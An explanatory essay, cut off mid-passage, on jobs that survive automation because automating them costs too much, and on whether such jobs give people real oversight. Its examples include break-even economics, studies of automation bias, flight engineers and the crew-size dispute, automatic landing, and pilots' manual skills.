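# Jobs that survive because automating them costs too much, and whether they give people oversight of machines

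## How cost can stop automation, and what counts as oversight

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines, and it rarely takes over a whole operation at once. In aviation, mining, warehousing and shipping, and more recently in checking what AI systems produce, machines do much of the work and people do the rest. People may still do this work because machines cannot yet do it, or because buying, installing and running a capable machine would cost more than the wages it would save. The second reason is called a cost barrier. The work that people still do in an otherwise automated operation is called the remaining job.

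The reason a job survives matters for safety as well as for employment. Someone working inside an automated operation may notice that a machine is going wrong and stop it. If the person is there anyway to do another task, that protection costs nothing extra. But if the person is there only because automating the job costs too much, the protection lasts only until the machine gets cheap enough. It may also never have existed, since a worker who packs boxes beside a robot does not necessarily see what the robot's software is doing or have any means of stopping it. Oversight here means the ability to notice that an automated system is failing and to stop or correct it in time. Whether a person has oversight is a separate question from why they are still there.

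### Who gets which task

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call the division of labour between the two "function allocation". In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes three traditional strategies, based on Rouse's 1991 classification. Comparison allocation gives each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Leftover allocation automates everything that machines can do and gives people the rest. Economic allocation gives a task to a person if automating it would cost more than hiring someone, even where the technology exists.

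The founding document of research on function allocation, the division of work between people and machines, is a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report is famous for its list of what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) points out that the report also mentioned economic issues and the maintenance of skills as considerations that might affect whether a person or a machine should do a task.

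Inagaki objects that neither leftover nor economic allocation takes any account of the human being. Operators may not know whether they or the automation are responsible for a function, and nothing guarantees that the resulting job is satisfying. Suppose a factory keeps an inspector because a camera system is too expensive. Comparing prices determines who checks the parts, but not whether the inspector should also watch the robot that made them.

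### Four reasons a person stays

A job can survive in an automated operation for four reasons: automating it costs too much, no machine does it well enough, the law requires a person, or workers have won an agreement that protects the job or makes removing it expensive. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control that the field still cites, Bainbridge (1983) expected people to remain because automating some modes of operation would cost more than the product justified, and because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

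In practice the reasons overlap. Certification is a legal requirement and also part of a machine's fixed cost, and a threatened strike has a cost too. Cost and capability are the hardest to separate. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, an article on the economics of adopting AI, argues that developers could reach virtually any level of AI performance at some price, so if a system does not exist, the data and computing for it must cost too much. Taken literally, this makes nearly every gap in capability a cost barrier, so calling something a cost barrier no longer explains anything.

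It is more useful to say that cost explains a job only when a machine already does the same task to the required standard somewhere, and the employer has turned it down because of its price. If no such machine is working anywhere, missing capability is the better explanation, even if unlimited money might produce one. A quick way to check any claim about cost is to ask whether the person would still be employed if the machine were free. If so, something other than cost explains why the job survives.

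### The break-even rule

The price comparison fits in one line. A firm that cares only about cost automates a task if

F/N + m + q·x < w·t

Here F is the yearly fixed cost of the machine (buying, installing, integrating and certifying it, spread over its life) and N is the number of items it handles in a year. Running the machine costs m per item. The machine passes a share q of items to a person because it cannot handle them, and each of these exceptions costs x. The wage is w, and t is the time a person needs per item. The left side is the average cost of an item with the machine, and the right side is the cost without it. Only F/N changes with volume, so the break-even volume is F divided by (w·t − m − q·x).

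In an invented example, a worker paid $30 an hour takes 20 seconds per item, which costs about 16.7 cents. A machine costs $200,000 a year plus 2 cents an item, and it passes on 2% of items at 50 cents each, which adds an average of one cent per item. Automation therefore saves 13.7 cents an item before fixed costs, and the machine pays for itself at about 1.46 million items a year. That volume is roughly 8,100 hours of human work, or four full-time jobs. Automating would cost 43 cents an item in a plant that handles half a million items a year and 7 cents in one that handles five million, so the same job survives only in the smaller plant.

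If the machine passed 20% of items on to people as exceptions, the break-even volume would rise to about 4.3 million. Above roughly 29%, no volume would be large enough, because exceptions and running costs would cancel the entire wage saving. Cheaper AI lowers the break-even volume by reducing fixed and running costs.

The rule leaves out anything the worker does beyond processing items, such as sometimes catching a failure in the wider system. The yearly value of catching failures is the probability of a failure that year, times the chance that the worker catches it, times the damage prevented. If there is a 1% chance each year of a $20 million accident, and the worker has a 50% chance of catching it, the worker's presence is worth an extra $100,000 a year.

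A firm has a financial reason to count only the share of the damage that it would bear itself. If neighbours, customers and taxpayers would bear 80%, the firm counts $20,000. Adding the whole damage to the yearly cost of automating raises the break-even volume to about 2.2 million items, while adding only the firm's share raises it to 1.6 million. Between those two volumes, the firm saves money by removing a person who is worth more to society as a whole than they cost. Liability law can narrow the gap by making the firm pay for more of the damage, and a rule that requires a person can override the calculation.

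All of this depends on the middle factor, the chance of catching the failure. If that chance is zero, the worker is worth only the wage for the items.

### What happens when a firm can automate part of a task

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), by a group centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tries to quantify this kind of comparison for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. It starts with a hypothetical bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each. About 6% of their work is checking ingredients, so a camera system that did the checking could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. The paper calls the break-even volume the "minimum viable scale". It estimates that only 23% of the pay going to vision tasks across the American economy was worth automating at the costs of the time. According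 to Brookings, even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, but the share could reach 88% if providers sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices.

That model treated each task as all or nothing. Its successor, in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), lets a firm choose how much accuracy to buy. More accuracy saves more labour, but it takes more training data, more computing or a larger model, each with diminishing returns, so the last few points before human-level accuracy are expensive. A firm keeps paying until a further dollar spent on accuracy would save less than a dollar in wages. It automates the task fully if it reaches the accuracy the job requires; if it stops short, it automates the task partially and people finish what the system leaves undone. If the fixed cost alone exceeds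 the possible savings, the firm does not automate the task at all.

To turn accuracy into labour saved, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Write H for the uncertainty about the right answer. The share of labour saved is

(H before anyone looks − H after the AI has looked) / (H before anyone looks − H an employer tolerates)

with a ceiling of 100%. The assumption underneath is that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to resolve. Experiments on reaction and reading times support it, though it is a long step from pressing a button in a laboratory to inspecting a truck.

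The costs come from an experiment in which the researchers trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of task complexity, data and model size. Returns fall quickly on the curve they fitted to the results. For a task with two possible answers, a small system saved 80% of the labour. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times larger raised that to 91%. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same expansion raised the saving from 35% to 75%.

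Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 vision tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. To estimate the accuracy each task requires, they asked 3,778 online survey panel members familiar with the occupations about typical error rates in late 2023. The paper calls these respondents "domain experts". If every firm has to build its own system, automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for work that computer vision could do (8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation). If one system serves every firm in the economy, the figure is 99.6%, and nearly all of it (95.8%) is full automation. The 11% is not directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because the newer model excludes the non-visual part of each task and accounts for the number of separate judgements the task involves.

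This result is awkward for the paper's main claim that partial automation is often the long-run outcome and not a stage on the way to full automation. The claim holds for firms that each build their own system, but when firms share one, the same calculation leaves people very little of the work. Li and colleagues reasonably treat economy-wide sharing as an upper bound, since it assumes that one system fits everybody's version of a task. They also put the total at under 4% of all American pay, because most work is not visual. Still, the contrast suggests that cost protects jobs more because firms are small and separate than because the tasks are difficult.

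The model is of little use for understanding oversight because it includes the wages saved but not the cost of errors, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. It therefore has no term for the value of catching a failure. They do at one point describe partial automation as "retaining human oversight", but the people in their model finish uncertain cases, which is different from overseeing the system. Their running example is radiology, where an AI system might sort scans into normal and abnormal. If the radiologist then looks only at the abnormal ones, nobody will see a tumour in a scan that the system marked as normal.

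### Five conditions for oversight

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), oversight is effective only if the person overseeing has the power to influence events, knowledge of the situation, control over his or her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. For judging actual jobs, it helps to divide these conditions slightly differently, into information, time, authority, skill and motive. A job that lacks any one of the five does not provide oversight. How much of each is enough depends on the setting.

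Information means that signs of the failure reach the person and that the person takes them in. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nothing looks wrong until it is too late to save the process. Vigilance experiments from around 1950 indicate that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone then has to notice if an alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

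People also trust machines too much, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. They miss problems that the system has not flagged and follow advice that is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), both effects, known from aviation and monitoring work, also occur with AI. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traced over-reliance to the way people divide limited attention, so laziness is not the whole explanation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, measures the bias by counting the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. This measure, taken from an earlier review, separates the machine's influence from ordinary human error.

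Oversight can also fail because people have too little time to act. If an engine fails during a take-off run, Inagaki notes, the pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, assess it, decide whether to abort and start slowing down. Time matters in slower processes too. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge points out that someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has had no such preparation. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. Where that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought the plant should not be built. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed findings on whether time pressure also makes people more credulous, but even a sceptical person may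 be unable to respond within two seconds.

Authority is the practical power to stop or correct the system. A ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Inagaki reproduces, shows how people gradually lose this power. At step five, the computer acts only if a person approves. At step six, the person has a limited time to object before it acts, and at step seven it acts first and informs the person afterwards. From step six upwards, the human no longer has final authority, even though a person is still present.

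Skills fade when people don't use them. In Bainbridge's account, a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced, and may make the process swing back and forth when taking over. People take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the work calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The suggested remedies were a spell of hands-on control in every shift or regular practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to take over. Under economic allocation, a firm has little reason to make that investment unless it would bear the damage from a failure.

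Motive is the easiest condition to overlook. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) warns that poor working conditions may erode both motivation and attention, which makes Inagaki's remark about job satisfaction relevant to safety. Bainbridge ranked monitoring without skill among the worst types of job, describing it as very boring yet very responsible. Small inconveniences matter too. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. Labelling data is very different from running a reactor, but in many remaining jobs it also takes more effort to disagree with the machine than to agree. Designers can help by making the job more meaningful, as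 *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends, though keeping people alert also costs money.

### Blame without control

A person can fail every part of this test and still take the blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what the technology did.

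One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the coolant level, and the gauge the operators used instead was misleading. Believing that there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. In terms of the five conditions, the operators had enough authority to override a safety system but lacked the information to use it well, and their intervention made matters worse. The formula above includes the chance that a person catches a failure, so it should also include the chance that a person turns a small failure into a large one.

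Different conditions for oversight were missing on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up into a stall. The crew had a little over four minutes and, at first, plenty of height, but they lacked practice and clear information. The two younger pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft. The stall warning stopped when the wing's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it came back whenever a pilot began to correct the stall. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. US aviation rules similarly make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do.

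Operators do not always take the blame, and Elish gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the software and the manufacturer were blamed. The story became public only after months of inquiry, and the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong. Elish's argument also rests on a handful of famous accidents and concerns public perception, mostly American, more than legal liability. It does not show how often operators are blamed unfairly, but it does show that a regulation or job title that makes someone responsible is no evidence that the person could have done anything.

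Blaming the operator also affects the cost calculation, although Elish does not make this point. The firm may bear a smaller share of the damage, so an employer could have a financial reason to keep a person beside the machine even when that person has almost no chance of catching a failure.

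## The flight engineer: a monitoring job that airlines removed

A long-range airliner of about 1950 had five people in its cockpit. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) lists the Boeing Stratocruiser's crew as a captain, a first officer, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, who watched the aircraft's systems. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), a paper from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, shows the number falling to four in the de Havilland Comet (1952), three in the Boeing 747-300 (1983) and two in the Airbus A350 (2015).

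The flight engineer's job is the most useful of these for studying oversight because it was largely to watch machinery for faults. For years, airlines also flew some jets with two people in the cockpit and others with three, so we can compare their accidents, though the comparison is less clear-cut than either side in the dispute hoped.

### Radio operators and navigators

Radio operators kept their jobs as long as only Morse code would carry far enough. Over land, voice radio had mostly replaced them before the Second World War. Radio Age (1941) noted that this also increased an aircraft's payload by removing "160 pounds of radio operator". Ocean flights needed Morse code until the early 1950s, when high-frequency radios let pilots talk to distant stations themselves.

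Navigators were harder to replace. They fixed the aircraft's position by measuring the height of stars with a sextant. Frow, a British long-haul pilot, recalls in *Flight deck changes over 50 years* that a three-star fix was about fifteen minutes old by the time it was on the chart. A jet flying at 550 miles an hour would have covered nearly 140 miles in that time.

The first serious rival was Doppler radar, which bounced beams off the surface below to measure speed and sideways drift. Its errors built up over a flight. In one series of tests, according to Time's *Errors in the Air*, a quarter of the aircraft observed were more than 40 miles from where their Doppler sets placed them. Kahn writes in *History of Trans-Oceanic Navigation and Communication at Seaboard* that one American airline tried Doppler and rejected it. The radar could fail over smooth water, and the electronics overheated.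 A British radio system with moving paper maps was extremely unreliable. Inertial navigation finally worked. It uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate position from the aircraft's own movements, without any outside signal. By the end of 1970, Seaboard had put two sets in every aircraft and no longer used navigators.

Pan Am replaced its navigators too early. The airline was dismissing them and installing inertial navigation sets in 1968, according to a former pilot who joined that year and was quoted by the aviation blog Jetwhine (2024). In 1969 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, again required a navigator on some Pacific flights, and Pan Am sent its 200 most junior pilots to navigation school. These jobs lasted more because the technology was inadequate than because it cost too much. Throughout the 1960s, Seaboard was willing to buy a replacement for its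 navigators but could not find one that worked.

### What the flight engineer watched

McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, trace the job to 1933, when Pan Am began carrying a mechanic to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. By the time of the large piston airliners and early jets, the engineer sat sideways behind the pilots, facing a panel of gauges and switches. Lothrop (2015), in *Plumbers in the Sky*, lists the engineer's systems as hydraulics, cabin pressure, fuel, electricity and air conditioning. The engineer monitored and operated these systems, and early engines needed a lot of adjustment.

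The engineer also watched the pilots, from a seat set back from theirs that gave a good view of what they were doing. Frow remembers engineers as often very effective monitors who "saved the day" on several occasions.

Automation replaced the work in two ways. Automatic controls took over much of the operating, so there was less to adjust. Computers then took over much of the watching. On an old panel, a person had to scan the gauges and notice the one needle in the wrong place. In a modern cockpit a central screen shows engine readings and alerts, and the pilots can call up a diagram of each system, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains. Cathode-ray displays and digital flight-management systems reached airline cockpits in 1982, according to FlightGlobal. When Boeing redesigned the three-person 747-300 as the two-person 747-400, it eliminated 600 dials and gauges, by the count in AirlineRatings'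 *How have aircraft cockpits changed over the decades?*

Smaller jets could fly with two pilots without the screens. The FAA certified the Douglas DC-9 for a two-pilot crew in 1965 and the Boeing 737 in 1967, both with conventional instruments.

### The fight over the third seat

For much of this period, the law decided whether an aircraft had to carry a flight engineer. After a series of accidents, the US government held hearings on crew size in 1947. Pilots and engineers wanted a third person in large aircraft, while airlines argued that domestic flights no longer needed any of the engineer's old duties. In 1948 regulators required an engineer on every transport aircraft with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds, regardless of the cockpit workload. The FAA replaced this rule in 1965 with a test based on workload.

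By then the third seat had become a union issue. At the start of the jet age, airlines and unions fought over whether the person in it should be a fully trained pilot, who could earn up to $22,000 a year, or a mechanic, who could earn up to $12,000. Time reported that a strike over this at Western Air Lines was costing the company $35,000 a day, nearly as much as three top-paid mechanics earned in a year.

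The 737 shows the effect of bargaining most clearly. Its certificate allowed two pilots, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted three, and in 1970 arbitrators gave United's pilots a three-person crew for the length of their next contract. Western, Wien and Frontier then adopted three-person crews too. Frontier's pilots gave up the third crew member in 1976, and ALPA's *Flying the Line* records that the union's president put their local leadership into trusteeship over crew size. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and a presidential board settled the dispute two years later. United kept three people in its 737s until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

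On the 737, the third crew member stayed because of the union, even though the machine that could replace them was effectively free. The airline had already paid for an aircraft that two people could fly.

Airlines argued that a two-person cockpit would cost less. A manufacturer designs and certifies the cockpit once and spreads that expense over every aircraft it sells, whereas an airline pays a third crew member for as long as the aircraft flies. Boeing also gave the 757 and 767 identical cockpits so that pilots could fly both types on one qualification. ALPA argued that a third crew member made flying safer by relieving overloaded pilots, looking out for other aircraft and providing cover if a pilot collapsed. It also argued that the new automation was less reliable than manufacturers claimed and sometimes added to the work.

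### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, for a crew of two pilots. The pilots' union, ALPA, objected strongly. In March 1981 President Reagan set up a task force and gave it 120 days to review the FAA's decision and say whether two people could safely fly the coming generation of jets, including the 757 and 767. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981), it came out of an agreement that averted a walkout by the union. The task force's three members were John McLucas, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Howard Leaf of the Air Force. McLucas had once run the FAA, so he was not an ideal choice to review its decision.

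They held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits and had teams of specialists examine accidents, rule violations, near misses and pilots' workload. They noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that a crew of two was as safe, while those used to two-person crews saw no difference.

Douglas's evidence on workload was weak because it came from timing physical tasks in the cockpit, while watching instruments is mostly mental. Douglas conceded that the method did not capture mental effort, but McLucas and colleagues accepted it because nobody had a properly validated alternative. They believed no practical experiment could separate the effect of crew size from differences in training, personality and cockpit design, so they turned down the unions' proposal to test each new aircraft with both crew sizes and were left with the safety record as evidence.

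In July the three members unanimously concluded that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and potentially the 757 and 767 as designed, and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They saw no reason for larger aircraft to need more than two, as long as very long flights carried relief crews. They also urged the FAA to speed up work on electronic collision warnings. Boeing had planned to equip the first 767s for three people, but FlightGlobal reports that the 757 and 767 were both delivered in 1982 with two-person cockpits.

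Engineers kept their jobs on older aircraft built around their panel. According to Frow, they lasted at British Airways until 2002, when the airline grounded its three-person 747s because of cost. This is the only period when a cost barrier probably explains the job. A two-person 747 had been flying for years, but giving an old aircraft a new cockpit would have meant redesigning and recertifying it. Airlines presumably found it cheaper to keep paying engineers until the aircraft was no longer worth flying.

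### Accidents with two people and with three

McLucas and colleagues analysed 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets. They called 74 crew-related, meaning investigators had listed a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
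| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on 747s accounted for most of it. In the last row, three-person crews did better, probably because their flights were longer. Dividing one set of rates by the other shows that two-person flights averaged just under an hour and three-person flights nearly two hours. Most accidents happen around take-off and landing, so an airline that makes many short flights looks worse per hour.

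The task force called the two records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that two-person aircraft were "at least as safe". The second statement does not follow from the first. The rates imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With numbers that small, a 95% confidence interval for the two-person accident rate per departure runs from about half the three-person rate to nearly 40% above it.

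The aircraft also differed. The two-person group consisted of small, fairly new twin-engine jets, while the three-person group mixed first-generation jets, such as the Boeing 707, with large wide-bodied aircraft on long routes. A newer design may have fewer accidents because its engines and instruments are better, whatever the size of its crew. Comparisons with later decades are even less reliable, because airlines removed the engineer at about the same time as better displays, collision warnings and improved crew training arrived.

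The 737 came closest to a fair test, since some airlines flew it with two people and others with three. Accident rates did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the three-person fleet was small. Results also depended on which accidents an analyst included. The FAA had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews, but that advantage disappeared when the task force applied the FAA's criteria more consistently, which excluded 50 accidents. ALPA got the opposite result for short- and medium-range aircraft by adding propeller-driven airliners to the two-person group.

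Some evidence favoured keeping a third crew member. In voluntary safety reports, two-person crews described straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews did. When three-person crews reported near misses in which they saw the other aircraft in time to take evasive action, the third person had spotted it first in 37% of cases, despite having the worst view. The task force gave this evidence little weight because nobody had verified the reports and many did not state the crew size. It also cited a study of landing accidents, which found that the third crew member had warned of a deviation in only two of twelve approaches. However, that study covered only accidents, so it left out any flights on which a warning had prevented one.

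Individual accidents give evidence both for and against having a third crew member. In 1978 a Boeing 727 with a three-person crew hit a Cessna over San Diego, and 144 people died. A controller had told the crew about the smaller aircraft, but they lost sight of it. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots had to steer by varying the power of the two remaining engines. Extra people were useful because nobody had planned for this emergency. The flight engineer dealt with the damaged systems and consulted maintenance staff by radio, while an off-duty instructor who was on board by chance worked the throttles. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

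### Where the oversight went

For the aircraft's systems, the engineer met all five conditions for oversight reasonably well. The engineer had information from the gauges, time to respond to the many faults that developed slowly, and practical authority through the switches on the panel. Operating the systems on every flight kept the engineer's skills fresh and provided something to do besides watch. But there was already less of this work to do, and airlines told the task force that a third person with too little work became bored and distracted the pilots. The airlines had an interest in saying this, but their claim fits Bainbridge's low opinion of jobs that consist only of monitoring.

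The engineer was less able to act as a check on the pilots. An engineer who saw a mistake could speak up but could not take over the controls, and Frow remembers captains of the 1950s who "brooked little input" from their crews. In many of the accidents that McLucas and colleagues reviewed, only the person at the controls could have acted soon enough.

Computers took over most of the system monitoring, and they check readings continuously, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. The pilots took over deciding what to do about alerts, and they must also notice when the computer is wrong, without a specialist beside them. Machines did not take over the job of watching the pilots in the same way. Inside the cockpit, the pilots now have only each other as a check, and proposals to leave one pilot at the controls would remove that check too.

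## Automatic landing: why pilots still land most flights by hand

Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, but pilots still land nearly every flight by hand. British European Airways made the first automatic landing with passengers aboard on 10 June 1965, in a Trident jet arriving at Heathrow from Paris. The European Commission's research magazine reported in 2019 that, by some estimates, about 1% of commercial flights land automatically. One airline pilot's tally for a year is close to that rough figure, with six automatic landings in about 570 flights. The pilot made all six to qualify on new equipment or to stay in practice.

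### How an airliner lands itself

The aircraft follows two radio beams, which together make up the instrument landing system (ILS). The localizer beam comes from beyond the far end of the runway and shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the centre line. The glideslope beam comes from near the touchdown point and shows whether the aircraft is above or below the correct descent path, usually a three-degree slope. The autopilot keeps the aircraft close to the centre line and the descent path, while an automatic throttle holds the speed.

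The glideslope can't guide the aircraft in the last moments before touchdown, so the computer uses a radio altimeter, which measures height precisely by bouncing radio waves off the ground. At about 50 feet, the computer reduces power and raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. After touchdown, many systems keep following the localizer to steer along the runway, and automatic brakes slow the aircraft.

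If the autopilot fails during the flare, the pilots have only a few seconds to react. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certification rules, in *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022), therefore distinguish between two kinds of system. After a fault, a "fail-passive" system leaves the aircraft steady on its path but does not complete the landing, so the pilot takes over. A "fail-operational" system can still complete the landing. It typically has three autopilots whose results are compared, so if one differs, the other two continue without it.

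Fail-operational systems also have an alert height of at least 100 feet and normally no more than 300. If part of the system fails above that height, the crew usually breaks off the approach and climbs away (a go-around). Below it, they ignore the fault and let the aircraft land. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) requires the chance of losing the whole system below the alert height to be "extremely remote". Bainbridge wanted this kind of reliable automatic response for failures that happen too fast for people to handle.

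### Why pilots rarely use it

Many runways cannot support automatic landings because of the cost. The European Commission says that the radio equipment is expensive, that few airports have it, and that nearby mountains make it unusable at others. Landing in thick fog also requires more reliable transmitters and better runway lighting than an ordinary instrument approach.

Aircraft equipment was also a cost barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, when manufacturers charged so much for automatic landing that few airlines could justify it. A senior Boeing executive could not see why British Airways wanted it on the 757, since North America had only two or three runways where an airline could make full use of it. British Airways had twelve on its domestic routes alone, and a lot of fog, so it could spread the fixed cost over many more landings that would otherwise have been diversions or cancellations.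 Electronics later became cheaper, and larger airliners began to include at least a basic version as standard.

Airlines must also get approval, train their crews and maintain the equipment. FedEx, for example, required each aircraft to make a practice automatic landing every 30 days to remain available for flights into the thickest fog.

Pilots land by hand on clear days even when both the aircraft and the runway have the equipment for automatic landing. The airline and airport have already paid the fixed cost, but automating the landing saves no wages because both pilots are on board anyway. The saving from each landing in the break-even formula is therefore zero, so any extra running cost makes the manual landing cheaper.

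The main ongoing drawback of automatic landing is lost runway capacity. Aircraft and vehicles near the runway can distort the localizer signal, so in fog controllers keep them well clear and leave longer gaps between arrivals. When fog covered Heathrow in December 2006, these precautions cut its capacity from about 60 landings an hour to about 30. Most of the airlines there had suitable aircraft and had expected to operate normally.

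In better weather, controllers do not usually protect the signal, which makes automatic landings riskier. A pilot who flew the Boeing 747, writing on the aviation site Code7700, remembers trucks driving through the beam just before touchdown. The site also describes Singapore Airlines Flight 327, whose captain chose an automatic landing under low cloud, as the airline's manual recommended. Nobody had cleared the area around the beam. About 50 feet above the runway, the Boeing 777 began to bank left. The captain pressed the go-around switch, but according to Code7700 the aircraft still touched down, about 420 metres past the start of the runway.

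Wind limits what automatic landing systems can do. The European Commission gives a maximum crosswind of 46 kilometres an hour, about 25 knots, for automatic landings. For the Airbus A320, the flight-simulator project FlyByWire lists limits of 20 knots for crosswinds and 10 knots for tailwinds. Automatic systems also cope poorly with gusts, because engineers limit how quickly the systems respond. Some pilots also dislike automatic landings. The 747 pilot found the touchdowns "hit and miss", smooth on one landing and bone-jarring on the next.

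If every airport received the ground equipment free, more flights could land in fog, but pilots would probably still land most flights by hand in good weather.

Satellite guidance could reduce the ground cost but not remove it, because the airport still needs a station that corrects errors in the satellite signal and broadcasts the corrections to approaching aircraft. It could also reduce the gaps between arrivals in fog, because there is no localizer beam to distort. EASA's rules allow the most advanced version for landings in very low visibility. However, *Operational Integration Potential of Regional Uncrewed Aircraft Systems into the Airspace System* (2023) described the highest category of ILS as the only system then supporting routine automatic landings.

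Landing by camera would need no radio equipment on the ground. *LARD* (2023), a collection of images for training AI to recognise runways, presents help for pilots as the first step and puts fully autonomous landing in the "far future". Ordinary cameras also cannot see through thick fog, where automatic landing is most valuable.

### Does landing by hand keep pilots in practice?

Landing by hand gives pilots regular but brief practice. Barry (2018), in *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, examined a year of data from about 14,000 Airbus A319 flights, which averaged 72 minutes in the air. On nearly 80% of them, the pilots flew manually for only about four minutes, including the time after take-off.

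Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which skills pilots keep when they work this way. They put 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator for about five hours. Each pilot flew with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine instructions but offered no advice.

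The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read instruments and handle the controls, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and its on-screen steering cues switched off. They made few significant errors on the approach, and when they strayed from the beams, they noticed quickly and went around. They controlled their speed less well during go-arounds. In one of the two manual conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases. The experiment did not score touchdowns.

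The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route, only one made no significant errors. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum permitted height.

Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the warnings that identify instrument failures and introduced three faults. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter gave a false reading, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, though the cockpit also had a correct altimeter. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and eight of them set it off four to 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with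 puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better.

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' minds were elsewhere 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). This fits the idea that people lose these skills when they stop following what the automation is doing. However, the study had 16 volunteers and no earlier test for comparison, so it cannot show that automation caused the weaknesses. Pilots who concentrate poorly might do worse with or without automation.

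Landing by hand gives pilots little practice at overseeing automation. Those few minutes of manual flying near the runway mainly exercise control of the aircraft, a skill pilots retained well. Oversight depends more on knowing where the aircraft should be and working out which instrument is wrong.

### The crash of Asiana Flight 214

Pilots can lack even the skill of handling the aircraft when airlines rely heavily on automation. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 hit a seawall while approaching San Francisco airport. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The runway's landing aids were out of service because of construction, and the pilot at the controls told investigators he had been "very concerned" about landing without them, KQED reported.

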